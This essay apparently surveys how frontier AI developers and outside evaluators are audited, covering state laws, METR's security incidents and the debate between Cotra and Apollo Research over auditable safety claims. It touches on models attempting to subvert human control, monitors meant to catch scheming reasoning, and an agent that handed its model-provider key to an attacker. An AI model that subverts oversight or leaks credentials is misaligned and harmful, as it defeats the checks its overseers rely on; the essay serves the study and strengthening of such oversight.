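Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. It also requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit covers only the developer's stated duties, so if the framework contains nothing about evaluation logs, an auditor could find full compliance without opening one.

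California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe and justify the redaction, as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves the full document, but not necessarily the transcripts behind it.

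New York's legislature passed a more useful rule for auditors in June 2025, as part of the RAISE Act. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for five years beyond the model's deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because of those amendments, the original recording duty may no longer apply.

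### Who checks the evaluators

Outside evaluators hold keys to unreleased models and store confidential transcripts. They also run their own harnesses, so their scores depend on the same four assumptions as a developer's. Anthropic reported that the three incidents it found in its evaluation runs resulted from a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment.

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two of its own security incidents. In March 2026, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to a model provider, which the agent provided. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits, which the provider had given METR for free, on public models.

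METR was slow to notice because large evaluations routinely produce heavy traffic and strange errors. Not everyone could see on its usage dashboard which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding limits, and nobody could set a spending cap on the key. Matching usage against a list of planned runs would have revealed calls that were not part of any evaluation.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing credentials. During the same period, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished data. The database behind the viewer was supposed to hold only non-sensitive material, but staff had included some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the viewer down during its initial response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security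 researcher eventually reported.

METR believes that nobody took sensitive data, because the attackers would have had to discover the bug, find the right transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. This inference is reasonable, but a complete log of database queries would be stronger evidence. METR has since expanded its logging of these queries, hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual use of keys.

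The incidents also show the difference between a control's design and its operation. In February, METR (2026) had described access controls that limited researchers to the transcripts they were authorised to view, and automated monitoring of logs from most of its platforms. Its controls had also helped it earn a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers only how controls are designed.

METR deserves credit for publishing an account that embarrassed it. Other evaluators may have had similar problems without disclosing them, and a system that relies on voluntary disclosure will miss some failures. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with power to withdraw accreditation. Meanwhile, a developer could ask an evaluator for the same evidence an auditor would want from the developer, such as access lists, records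 of changes to the harness and results from known-answer tests.

### Are there claims to audit?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the OpenAI review, doubts that developers' safety claims are ready for auditing. Her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that their statements are too vague to verify or disprove. She also argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge both the conclusions and the evaluators who reached them.

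Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplies four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not reveal a tendency towards it.
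- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines all four, so a company doesn't need standard claims before assessors arrive. But what counts as "strong tests" is still a matter of judgement, and Cotra's objection fully applies.

The objection is much weaker against claims about infrastructure. Whether two people approved every access to the weights in October is a precise question that auditors already have methods to answer. Apollo's third claim also depends on this kind of check, because nobody can use a log with gaps to conclude that a model never attempted subversion. Developers could therefore start with audits of their records while researchers work out how to measure alignment. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra urges, would still improve those audits, but it conflicts with terms that let a company redact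 the evidence behind a conclusion.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. A team with access may still examine the wrong systems, lack the skills to interpret them, or never test a control. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

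Outsiders can't obtain some evidence without access. METR, for example, could not have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring without it. But a safety case should cite what the assessors did with their access, because the fact that METR has employee-like access doesn't support any claim about the logs. A safety case might instead report that assessors picked 200 jobs from the cloud bill and found all 200 in the evaluation log. That result would support a specific claim about the logs, and another team could repeat the test.

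Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. A company might learn to produce every required document, including access reviews that nobody read, and auditors who want to be hired again might avoid difficult questions. Rules that specify exact controls would make this easier, especially when the technology changes faster than the rules.

Financial audits can turn into box-ticking, but they don't always, since auditors still give some companies adverse opinions on their controls. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They would also make companies disclose financial ties to their auditors. Auditors can test whether a control works without relying on paperwork, for instance by planting a false entry in a copy of the log and seeing whether the developer's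 staff notice.
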